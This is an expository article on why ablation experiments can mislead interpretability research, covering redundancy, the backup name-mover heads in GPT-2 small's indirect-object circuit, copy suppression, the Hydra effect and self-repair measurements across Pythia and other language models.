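# Redundancy, backup circuits and self-repair as obstacles to ablation-based claims of use

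## What an ablation is and what it is taken to show

Ablation is a method for studying a neural network in which a researcher disables one part of the network while it runs and observes how the output changes. In a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text, the part may be a whole layer or a single unit inside one. The researcher disables it by replacing the numbers it produces with numbers that carry no information about the text, leaving the model's trained weights unchanged. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts, mostly use ablation to decide whether a model relies on a given part.

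McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that ablation has close parallels in neuroscience and that some researchers have proposed it as the gold standard of evidence in interpretability. Their experiments gave reasons to doubt this. Ablating a layer often changed the output much less than the layer's contribution would suggest, because later layers contributed differently once it was gone. Other parts of a model may also already hold the same information, and the result depends on what the researcher replaces the ablated part with.

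### Presence, use and dependence

An ablation can bear on three different claims about a component. The first is presence, which means that the component's output carries information about some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun. The second is use, which means that later computation draws on that information to produce the answer in an ordinary run. The third is dependence, which means that the answer would be different without the component. These claims are easy to confuse, and most of the trouble with ablation comes from confusing use with dependence.

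Researchers usually establish that a property is present in a model's internal numbers by training a probe, a small classifier, to read it off them. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed that a probe's success is weak evidence that the model uses the property. They studied BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. They then removed that information from the representation just before the word-prediction step, and accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy to 62%, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left it near 90%. The phrase result applies only to that late point in the model. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries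 earlier and merely carry them along afterwards.

Activations can also affect a prediction when a probe recovers little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but replacing the activations at the positions that held the objects flipped the prediction. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those positions, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the prediction.

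Philosophers draw a parallel distinction in their accounts of when an inner state represents something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires that the state carry information, that the system be able to exploit that information, that exploiting it enable the relevant behaviour, and that the state play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. His example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A walker uses the information about the streets but not the information about the ink, so the map does not represent the ink.

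A model can use a component without depending on it if another component is enough to produce the same output. Suppose two stones strike a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If one stone were removed, the bottle would still break, and the same is true of the other, but it would be strange to conclude that neither stone had anything to do with it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies this old problem to neural networks. The philosopher David Lewis, whose theory of causation rests on what would have happened otherwise, held that counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Mueller argues that interpretability research takes the counterfactual theory for granted, and so systematically misses causes when several are each enough for the effect.

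The argument from ablation to use is roughly that if a model uses a property for a task, removing the property should make the model worse at the task, and if removing it changes little, the property contributes little to how the model does the task. Elazar and colleagues state both halves. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the narrower claim that putting values from an altered input into an ordinary run shows which values are "necessary to maintain" the behaviour, meaning that the behaviour depends on them. To infer use from dependence, a researcher also has to assume that the rest of the model carries on as before when the component is removed and that the replacement value only takes information away, and neither assumption is safe.

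### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. Each layer of the model computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running sum is the residual stream. A layer has two parts. Its attention layer consists of several attention heads, each of which can bring information from earlier positions to the current one. Its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) consists of many simple units, or neurons, and works on each position separately. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, the residual stream after layer l is

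z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) is the output of the attention layer and m(l) that of the MLP layer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call anything that adds its output to the residual stream a component, whether that is a whole layer, a single head or a single neuron.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector by a measure of its size, a step called normalisation, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the model then converts the logits into probabilities. When a task has one right answer and one plausible wrong one, researchers often record the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's.

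The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They gave GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, unfinished sentences about two people. One begins with Mary and John going to the store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

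The final vector is the sum of the token's original encoding and everything the components added. Once the rescaling factor is fixed, the logits are a linear function of that sum, so a researcher can calculate how much of the score of "Mary" came directly from a given head without ablating anything.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

An ablation replaces a component's output, and methods differ in what they replace it with. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another text, drawn at random. In all three, the replacement is statistically independent of the current input, as Li and Janson (2024) put it formally in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Researchers disagree about which method is best.

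McGrath and colleagues borrow from the theory of causal inference to say what an ablation measures. Let Z be a component's output, z its ordinary value on some prompt, and z′ the replacement. Let M stand for all the other components, m for their ordinary values on that prompt, and m′ for the values they take once Z has been changed. Y is the score of the answer. Then:

- Total effect: Y(Z = z′) − Y(Z = z), where the other components are free to respond.
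- Direct effect: Y(Z = z′, M = m) − Y(Z = z), where they stay at their ordinary values.
- Indirect effect: Y(Z = z, M = m′) − Y(Z = z), where the component itself keeps its ordinary value and only the others change.

Measuring a direct effect differs from measuring a total effect in where the researcher makes the replacement. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes both methods for an attention head. To measure the direct effect, the researcher subtracts the head's output from the residual stream at the end of the model and adds the replacement there, where no later component can react. To measure the total effect, as an ordinary ablation does, the researcher replaces the output where the head produces it and lets the rest of the model run.

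By these formulas, ablating a helpful component gives a negative number because the score goes down. But researchers also describe a component's direct effect as the amount it adds to the score, so removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5 if nothing else changes.

A component can be important without having any direct effect. Only components working at the last token position can directly affect the prediction of the next token, so a head that works at an earlier position, marking "John" as a repeated name, can affect the prediction only through later heads that read the mark. This is one reason to measure importance by total effect. McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the size of its direct effect. They had expected at least as much damage, because ablation removes what the layer contributed directly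 to the answer and may also disrupt later layers that relied on it.

### A toy model with two explanations

McGrath and colleagues use a very small model to show how this can happen. It has an input u, a component x that copies the input, so that x = u, and a later component f that can respond to both. The output is their sum:

y = x + f(x, u).

They give two functions f for which setting x to 0 has no total effect. In the first, which they call erasure, f = −x, so the later component cancels whatever x wrote. In the second, which they call self-repair, the later component adds nothing (f = 0) when x = u and supplies the missing value (f = u) otherwise.

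Take u = 2, so that x = 2 in the intact model.

| Version | f, intact | y, intact | y with x set to 0, f held fixed | y with x set to 0, f free to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The ablation leaves y unchanged, at 0 with erasure and at 2 with self-repair, so the total effect of x is 0 in both cases. The direct effect is 2 in both, because removing x while holding f fixed lowers y by 2. The indirect effect cancels this. If x stays at 2 and f takes the value it has after the ablation, y rises by 2, from 0 to 2 with erasure and from 2 to 4 with self-repair.

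Each of the two measures gives the same value in both versions, yet the right verdict on x differs. With erasure, the 2 that x writes never reaches the output, whatever the input, so it is about right to conclude that x plays no part in producing y. With self-repair, that conclusion is wrong, because x supplies the whole of y in the intact run. The versions differ in what f contributes in the intact run, which is −2 with erasure and nothing with self-repair. This is easy to look up in a toy with two parts, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the researcher does not know in advance which of them acts as f.

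Unlike erasure, self-repair of this kind needs a second route to the information, because f can supply u only if it gets u from somewhere other than x. The perfect cancellation also depends on replacing x with 0. If x is set to 1 instead, erasure still gives 0, but the self-repairing version gives 1 + 2 = 3, more than the intact model produced.

### Two errors

An investigator who infers use directly from an ablation can make two kinds of error. One is to conclude that the model doesn't use a component when it does, because something else compensates for its removal, as in the self-repairing version of the toy model. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component that has a high direct effect, but can be removed without hurting performance, is irrelevant or is important and compensated for. The ablation result alone is consistent with both answers.

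The other error is to conclude that the model uses a component it does not use, when the replacement value itself caused the damage. Li and Janson distinguish two effects of ablation. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input, and only this effect bears on whether the model was using that information. The replacement can also bring in information that misleads later components, which they call spoofing. It may make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or it may clash with what the other components carry and produce a state that never arose in training.

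Suppose a head writes the same vector on every text, so its output carries no information about any of them. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may come to rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant offset, which zero ablation removes. Zero ablating this head may therefore make the model's output much worse, and a researcher could wrongly report that the model needs information the head extracted from the text. Mean ablation would not change the model's output here, because the head's mean output is the vector it always writes.

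One error understates a component's importance and the other overstates it, and both can affect a single measurement. A moderate drop in the score might mean that the model lost a lot of information and compensated for most of the loss, or that it lost no information and the replacement did some damage.

### Redundancy, backup and self-repair

Compensation takes different forms, and the literature does not always keep their names distinct. Redundancy means that several components already do the same job in the intact model. In an ordinary run of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, the set of heads that together pick out "Mary", some heads detect directly that "John" has occurred twice, while others, called induction heads, arrive at the same signal by a different route. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such arrangements to an OR gate, whose output is on if either input is on, so when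 both are on, switching one off changes nothing. If A and B affect the answer only through such a gate, removing A leaves every later contribution unchanged. A's direct and total effects are then both zero, and comparing them does not reveal that A was doing anything.

A backup component contributes little until another component fails. Wang and colleagues found that some heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, copy the right name to the output, and that other heads do so only when the name movers are ablated. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the logit difference on their prompts was 2.57 in the intact model and changed by only 0.28 when they ablated the three main name movers. They add that tests on the intact model can underrate the name movers, because other heads compensate for their loss, and can also underrate the backups, because these are not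 yet active.

Self-repair is a measured result, whatever mechanism produces it. Rushing and Nanda define it as the change in the answer's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. In their example, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A backup head could account for that figure, but so could erasure. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the early one can also remove the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. That counts as self-repair of 0.7x, although no component has taken over the early one's work. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that much of what is called self-repair comes from the ablation removing opposition that was already present in the intact model.

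## A case study: the backup heads of GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find the first known case of self-repair in a language model. They were trying to explain, from input to output, how GPT-2 small performs one simple task, indirect object identification (IOI). The full example about Mary and John reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where "Mary" is the indirect object and "John" the subject.

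Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other in 99.3% of cases and gave it an average probability of 49%. A person could solve every prompt by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly this, and sort them into seven classes.

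### Mapping the circuit

They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the answer directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. Ordinary ablation is too blunt for this, because it measures only a total effect. Their method, path patching, changes what a head contributes along one route only. Each prompt has an altered partner in which three unrelated names replace the originals, so that no name occurs twice and there is no right answer. The procedure then goes as follows:

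1. Run the model on both prompts and record every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the head under study set to its output from the altered prompt and all other heads held at their original outputs. Record what the receiving component, such as a later head, would now take in.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiving component that recorded input, and let everything after it respond as usual.

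The change in the logit difference measures how much that route matters. If the receiver is the end of the residual stream, this change is the head's direct effect, though it also includes the head's effect through the MLP layers because the method lets their outputs change.

To knock out a head completely, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing the head's output with its average over altered prompts from the same template, in which no name was repeated. The original prompts all contain a repeated name, so averaging over them would have preserved any signal of repetition in the head's output.

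Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, called name movers, strongly raise the logit difference by the direct route (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0). At the last position they attend mainly to "Mary", with an average attention probability of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they hedge the model's predictions to avoid high loss when it is wrong.

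A name mover could also copy "John", so something has to direct its attention. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), attend to the second "John" and alter the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Their output carries two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for where that name first occurred. When Wang and colleagues reversed the position signal alone, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Reversing the name signal alone only lowered it to 1.77.

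The position signal comes from earlier heads at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads rely on previous token heads, which copy information about "John" onto the next word, "went". The induction heads then attend to "went". Together with the name movers, the negative heads and the S-inhibition heads, these make 18 heads. The other eight were added to the circuit only after an ablation did little damage.

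### Removing the name movers

Most classes contained several heads that did much the same thing, so Wang and colleagues checked for name movers they had missed. They knocked out the three they had already found, all at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.38. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reproduces the backup effect with both mean and zero ablation.

When the other heads are held at their ordinary outputs, the name movers contribute more to the right answer than any other heads, and their attention and weights both indicate that they copy "Mary" to the output. The simple argument from ablation to use therefore leads to the false conclusion that the model hardly uses them.

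Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had helped a little were now the main contributors. The negative heads did less harm, and one of them, head 10.7, now favoured the right name. They named eight of the heads that now helped "backup name movers". Their main text describes these as the eight with the highest direct influence after the knockout, but in an appendix they acknowledge that they "arbitrarily" kept eight heads that belonged to no other class and whose effect exceeded a threshold of 2%. This excluded some S-inhibition heads that also contributed directly after the knockout.

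In the intact model the eight behave quite differently from one another:

- 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 closely resemble name movers.
- 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both.
- 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies it.
- 9.7 attends to the second "John". The main text has it copying that name, whereas the appendix says that it "writes negatively".

Two of these heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have responded to the knockout. They sit in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third, so they can't receive the name movers' output. Ahmad and colleagues leave both out of their own test of the circuit for this reason. At most, later MLP layers or the final normalisation could have changed how much the two heads' output affected the result. The two were included because Wang and colleagues selected the eight heads by the size of their effect after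 the knockout, not by how much that effect had grown. That rule also admits heads that were already contributing before the knockout. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), which measures interactions between heads, finds a compensation pattern in only five of the eight.

Wang and colleagues hypothesized, but did not test, that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. Dropout would favor networks with spare routes to an answer, since any one route may be missing.

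### Three tests of a circuit

The backup heads also made it harder to tell when a circuit is complete. If an important head can have no visible effect until another fails, a circuit may reproduce the model's behaviour and still leave out parts that matter. Wang and colleagues therefore set three criteria. Here M is the whole model, C is the circuit and F is the average logit difference. C∖K is the circuit with a set of heads K knocked out, in addition to everything outside C, which is always knocked out.

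- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit does about as well as the model.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so the two also agree when both suffer the same damage.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit there is some set K, not containing v, for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so each head makes a difference in at least one situation.

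"Interpretability in the Wild" explains the need for completeness with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to give the answer. An explanation that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher knocks out that circuit in both the explanation and the model, the explanation can no longer produce the answer, while the model still can.

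The full circuit scored 3.10 and the model 3.56, a gap of 0.46, or 13%. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads had a gap of only 0.1, so faithfulness alone would have favoured it. The completeness test revealed the omission, because knocking out whole classes of heads hurt the simpler circuit far more than the model.

Completeness is much harder to establish than to refute, since the circuit's 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes, and subsets that a search built head by head to maximize the mismatch. The full circuit passed the first two tests, but the search found subsets with mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common. So even an explanation that includes eight backup heads omits some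 of the model's backup mechanisms.

The minimality tests give the clearest figures on what the backup heads do. With the three name movers removed, the isolated circuit still had a logit difference of 2.11. Then removing 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2 and 9.7 in turn lowered it to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and 0.81. The largest drop came from removing 11.2, which favours "John" in the intact model, so its ordinary behaviour was a poor guide to what it would contribute once the name movers were gone. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely passed the tests, each changing the logit difference by about 1% of its original value.

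Name mover 9.6 passed the criterion because the circuit did better without it. Once 9.9 and 10.0 had been removed, removing 9.6 raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11, and the criterion depends only on the size of the change, not its sign.

### Suppression and backup

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to explain what the negative heads do, and in doing so accounted for part of the compensation. They focused on head 10.7, using both ordinary web text and IOI prompts. They found that when earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head mainly acts by attending back to that word and lowering its score. Given "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love", and lowering its score can help the model predict "war".

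To measure how much of the head's effect comes from copy suppression, they removed everything else the head does. This preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across the web text. On IOI prompts, copy suppression works against the right answer, because the name movers predict "Mary", a word already in the text, and the negative heads push that prediction down. If the name movers are missing, the negative heads have little to suppress and do less harm.

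McDougall and colleagues then calculated how much of the total compensation each component provides. Let x be a component's direct contribution to the logit difference in the intact model, and y its contribution after the ablation. For a component c downstream of the name movers,

share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i),

where the sum runs over all the downstream components. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a negative head goes from −1.5 to −0.7, a backup head from 0.1 to 0.9, and a third head from 0.2 to 0.6. The changes are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, so the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. The negative head gets as much credit as the backup head, although it opposes the right name both before and after.

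Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the net change among later components, a figure that does not measure how much of the name movers' lost contribution they restored. McDougall and colleagues attribute nearly all of that 39% to copy suppression. When they replaced what these heads receive from the name movers with values from an altered prompt, the heads attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John". But suppressing "Mary" less can raise a head's contribution only to zero, so this alone does not explain why Wang and colleagues saw 10.7 contribute towards the right name. For that, the head presumably has to suppress "John" more than "Mary".

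McDougall and colleagues calculated from the weights how a name mover's output changes the attention of later heads, using 141 names. They found that when a name mover writes a name, backup heads attend to that name less and negative heads attend to it more. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend to and copy "Mary" more, and makes the negative heads attend to and suppress it less.

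It is less clear which part of the name movers' output suppresses the backup heads. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the part that raises the score of "Mary" from the later heads' input, most backup heads hardly changed. That part was the obvious candidate, since it could indicate that the name has already been copied, but the signal must lie mostly in the rest of the output. McDougall and colleagues did not identify it.

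They also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so at least this part of the compensation does not require dropout.

### Is "backup" the right name?

Rushing and Nanda doubt that the backup heads act only when the name movers fail, as their name suggests. When they ran the model on more general text, they found cases in which the backup heads moved names with nothing ablated. The backup heads also began moving names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to the same cue, and that the name movers, which mostly come earlier in the model, usually respond first and cancel it. This is evidence against a strict division of labour, but they give no figures for how often the backup heads move names in ordinary text, so it does not show how much the two groups overlap.

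Ahmad and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the idea that a backup head is a spare that switches on when another head fails. When they weakened the signal from heads 9.6 and 9.9 in steps, four of the six backup heads that this could affect increased their contributions roughly in proportion, while the other two barely responded. "Backup" is therefore best read as a description of how some of these heads behave on IOI prompts, not as their function, which would imply that the model has no use for them until other heads fail.

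### How far one circuit generalises

This well-studied case refutes the general rule that a component was doing little if removing it has little effect, but one case can't show how often the rule fails. The prompts all follow a few closely related patterns, and small changes to them matter. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. They also left the MLP layers largely unexplained. Knocking out any one of these layers except the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later ones together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. That could be compensation again, or the result of removing so much of the model at once.

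Larger models share only part of the circuit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium and found one active negative head, which appears to suppress "John" directly and so help the right answer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared three models with about a billion parameters each, roughly ten times the size of GPT-2 small. Ablating the previous token heads cut accuracy by 82 percentage points in one model but raised it by 6 in another, OLMo. In the model that lost 82 points, ablating the heads that looked like name movers raised accuracy by 7 points, but ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads cut it by 53 points and lowered the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47.

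## Measurements across whole models: how much is compensated

To find out how often a small ablation effect hides a large contribution, researchers have to measure many components on many kinds of text. Earlier researchers found that trained networks often keep working when they lose parts, but they measured final performance, not how the remaining parts responded.

### Layer deletion and pruning

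Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from image classifiers after training. In VGG, an older design in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 110 layers, grouped into 54 modules, deleting one module usually made no noticeable difference.

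Like a transformer, a residual network adds each module's output to a running sum, so information can go through a module or skip it. With n modules there are 2ⁿ routes from input to output, and deleting one module removes only the half that pass through it. Veit and colleagues argue that the remaining routes don't depend much on the deleted ones, so the network behaves like an ensemble that has lost some of its members. If so, the network can tolerate the loss without the other modules responding to it. Performance fell slightly with up to 10 modules deleted and severely with 20.

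In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the output of one attention head at a time to zero in BERT and in a translation model. The intact translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, changed the score significantly when removed individually, and removing any one of four of those eight improved it. They concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model.

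The reported losses from removing encoder heads one at a time add up to about 2.6 BLEU points, but removing 80% of those heads at once lowered the score to around 30, a loss of roughly 6 points. The heads' collective contribution was therefore much larger than the single removals suggested.

The losses from separate removals can also add up to more than the loss from a joint removal. *Accordion* (2026) describes a language model that can run some of its layers a second time. In half of the reported comparisons, the losses from removing three of these repetitions separately added up to between three and six and a half times the loss from removing all three together. In the other half, the two figures nearly matched. *Accordion* concludes only that the effects are not independent, and notes that the mismatch does not by itself identify a compensation mechanism.

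In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model, and its score fell by only 0.15 BLEU points. But they kept training the encoder while they pruned it, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the removed ones had done. They kept the rest of the model fixed so that it could not compensate too. The experiment therefore shows how few heads the encoder needs once its weights have adapted, whereas an ablation measures the effect of removing heads while the other weights stay the same.

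Even without retraining, robustness to pruning does not show that anything compensates. A removed head may have done nothing for the task, its contribution may have been too small to change the answer, or other heads may already have been doing the same job. Compensation means that other components change their contributions after the removal, so a researcher has to measure those contributions before and after to detect it.

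### The Hydra study: ablating whole layers

McGrath and colleagues made this measurement in a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer language model from the Chinchilla family. Their 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, and each stopped just before the fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They recorded the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token minus the average logit across the vocabulary, because raising every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities.

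They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output at the last position with its output on another prompt from the collection. Individual replacements gave noisy results, so they averaged the effects of 15 replacements for each ablation.

If later layers did not respond to an ablation, a layer's direct and total effects would be equal in size. But the two were only weakly correlated, except in the late layers. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's score, lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named the attention response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when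 it lost one.

They call the sum of all these responses the compensatory effect. When the ablated component is attention layer k, it is

CE(k) = Σ ΔDE(a(l)) for l > k + Σ ΔDE(m(l)) for l ≥ k,

where ΔDE is a layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. The second sum starts at k because the MLP layer of the same layer comes after its attention layer.

Suppose an attention layer has a direct effect of 2.0 on the answer's logit. When that layer is ablated, the direct effect of a later attention layer rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and that of a later MLP layer rises from −1.2 to −0.4. The compensatory effect is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the logit falls by about 0.6 instead of 2.0. These numbers are invented, but the proportion is realistic, since compensation restored about 70% of the loss in the middle layers, where it was strongest.

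Compensation depended heavily on the depth of the ablated layer. Ablating an early layer did a lot of damage, but early layers had almost no direct effect, so later layers had little direct contribution to replace. The last layers had few layers after them that could respond. For the layers in between, the size of the compensatory effect closely followed that of the direct effect. The match was closest at layer 23, where the study reports that compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes.

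This figure measures how closely a straight line fits the relationship between direct and compensatory effects across the prompts, not the share of the loss that the model restored. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the fit would be perfect and the figure would be 100%. The slope of the line gives the share restored, which was below 1 at every layer past layer 13. So these ablations still lowered the answer's score, though by much less than their direct effects.

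The study's name also describes its strongest result poorly. Attention provided much more of the response in the earlier layers, but the MLP layers mattered more by layer 22. At layer 23, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less. This resembles the erasing version of the toy model, so a small total effect at layer 23 is less misleading than one caused by another attention layer taking over.

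The study measured whole layers, so it doesn't show which heads inside a layer responded. It also measured only contributions to the answer's score. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the compensating attention layer also supplies information that other layers would have taken from the ablated one.

### What the study shows about dropout

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads of GPT-2 small came from dropout. Chinchilla's developers trained it without dropout of single units or whole layers, but it still compensated. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the guess.

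It disproves the claim that compensation requires dropout, but dropout may still have helped produce the backup heads of GPT-2 small, since the two models differ in many other ways. Testing this would require training two copies of the same model, one with dropout and one without, and ablating the same heads in both.

Veit and colleagues trained one residual image classifier with stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen modules during training, and found that it tolerated the loss of a module only slightly better than an ordinary network. This suggests that such training may matter less than expected, although they measured overall accuracy rather than compensation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training sometimes breaks components by itself, which would reward robustness even without dropout.

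### Single heads on ordinary text

Replacing a whole layer is a drastic change, and Rushing and Nanda thought ablating one head at a time might give cleaner results. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens of the Pile, its training data, replacing the head's output with one from an unrelated text. They tracked the logit of the token that actually came next, which may not be the model's top prediction, and repeated the survey on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

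Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, so it can be negative. If an ablation removed a direct effect of 0.5 and lowered the logit by 0.7, the result would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call such cases downstream breakage rather than self-repair, because later components did worse without the head.

In every model family, many heads in the later layers showed partial self-repair, including heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. That model runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel, so only the final normalisation could have responded to the ablation of those last-layer heads.

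Most heads contribute noticeably on only a few tokens, so an average over all text would mostly cover tokens where ablating the head removes almost nothing. For each head, Rushing and Nanda therefore also averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest. These tokens matter most for claims about use, but they are not typical. When one head strongly predicts the next token, other components probably predict it too, and the amount of repair may differ on other tokens.

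The averages also hide large differences. Rushing and Nanda reject the idea that later components restore 70% of every late head's direct effect. They examined four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. Two were clearly repaired on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Another, head 20.14, often had a large direct effect that bore no clear relation to the change in the logit, which suggests that later components may make up for nearly all of it. On some tokens the repair was larger than the direct effect, so the model predicted the next token better without the head.

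Expressing repair as a percentage of direct effect makes the problem worse, because small direct effects can produce very large percentages. If a head has a direct effect of 0.01 on a token and the self-repair is 0.2, the repair rate is 2,000%, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. To report a percentage, Rushing and Nanda select the tokens with the highest direct effects, then set values below 0% to 0% and values above 100% to 100%. This makes the result easier to read, but it hides breakage (values below 0%) and overcorrection (values above 100%).

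The survey measures only the repair of direct effects, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a head that works mainly through other heads is ablated. Rushing and Nanda mention that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

### Model size and newer models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that larger models compensated less than smaller ones on IOI prompts. They compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they set the outputs of the heads that retrieve the right name to zero, a few at a time, starting with the heads that contributed most.

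They divide the result into parts that add up exactly. Let D be the direct contribution lost with the ablated heads and H the fall in the logit difference. Then

H = D − R − B − N,

where R is the reduction in copy suppression, B the change in what all other heads and MLP layers contribute, and N the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads set off 0.97 logits of repair, of which R supplied 0.32 and B 0.51.

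The top ten heads contribute different amounts in different models, so Gupta and colleagues compared the Pythia models at the point where each had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution.

| Logits, after a loss of 0.5 | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Restored by weaker copy suppression | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Restored by all responses together | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Remaining fall in the logit difference | about −0.05 (a slight gain) | about 0.38 |

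The smallest model more than made up for the loss, while the largest made up for about a quarter of it. Much of the difference comes from how strongly the intact models suppress the right name. Copy suppression takes away about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B, and the ablation can restore what was taken away. The attention heads outside both groups also responded less in the larger models. Gupta and colleagues report the same trend in OPT, another family of models.

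Setting outputs to zero can cause damage of its own, but compensation also occurs without zeroing. In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues deliberately did a poor job of rounding the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, without turning the heads off. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

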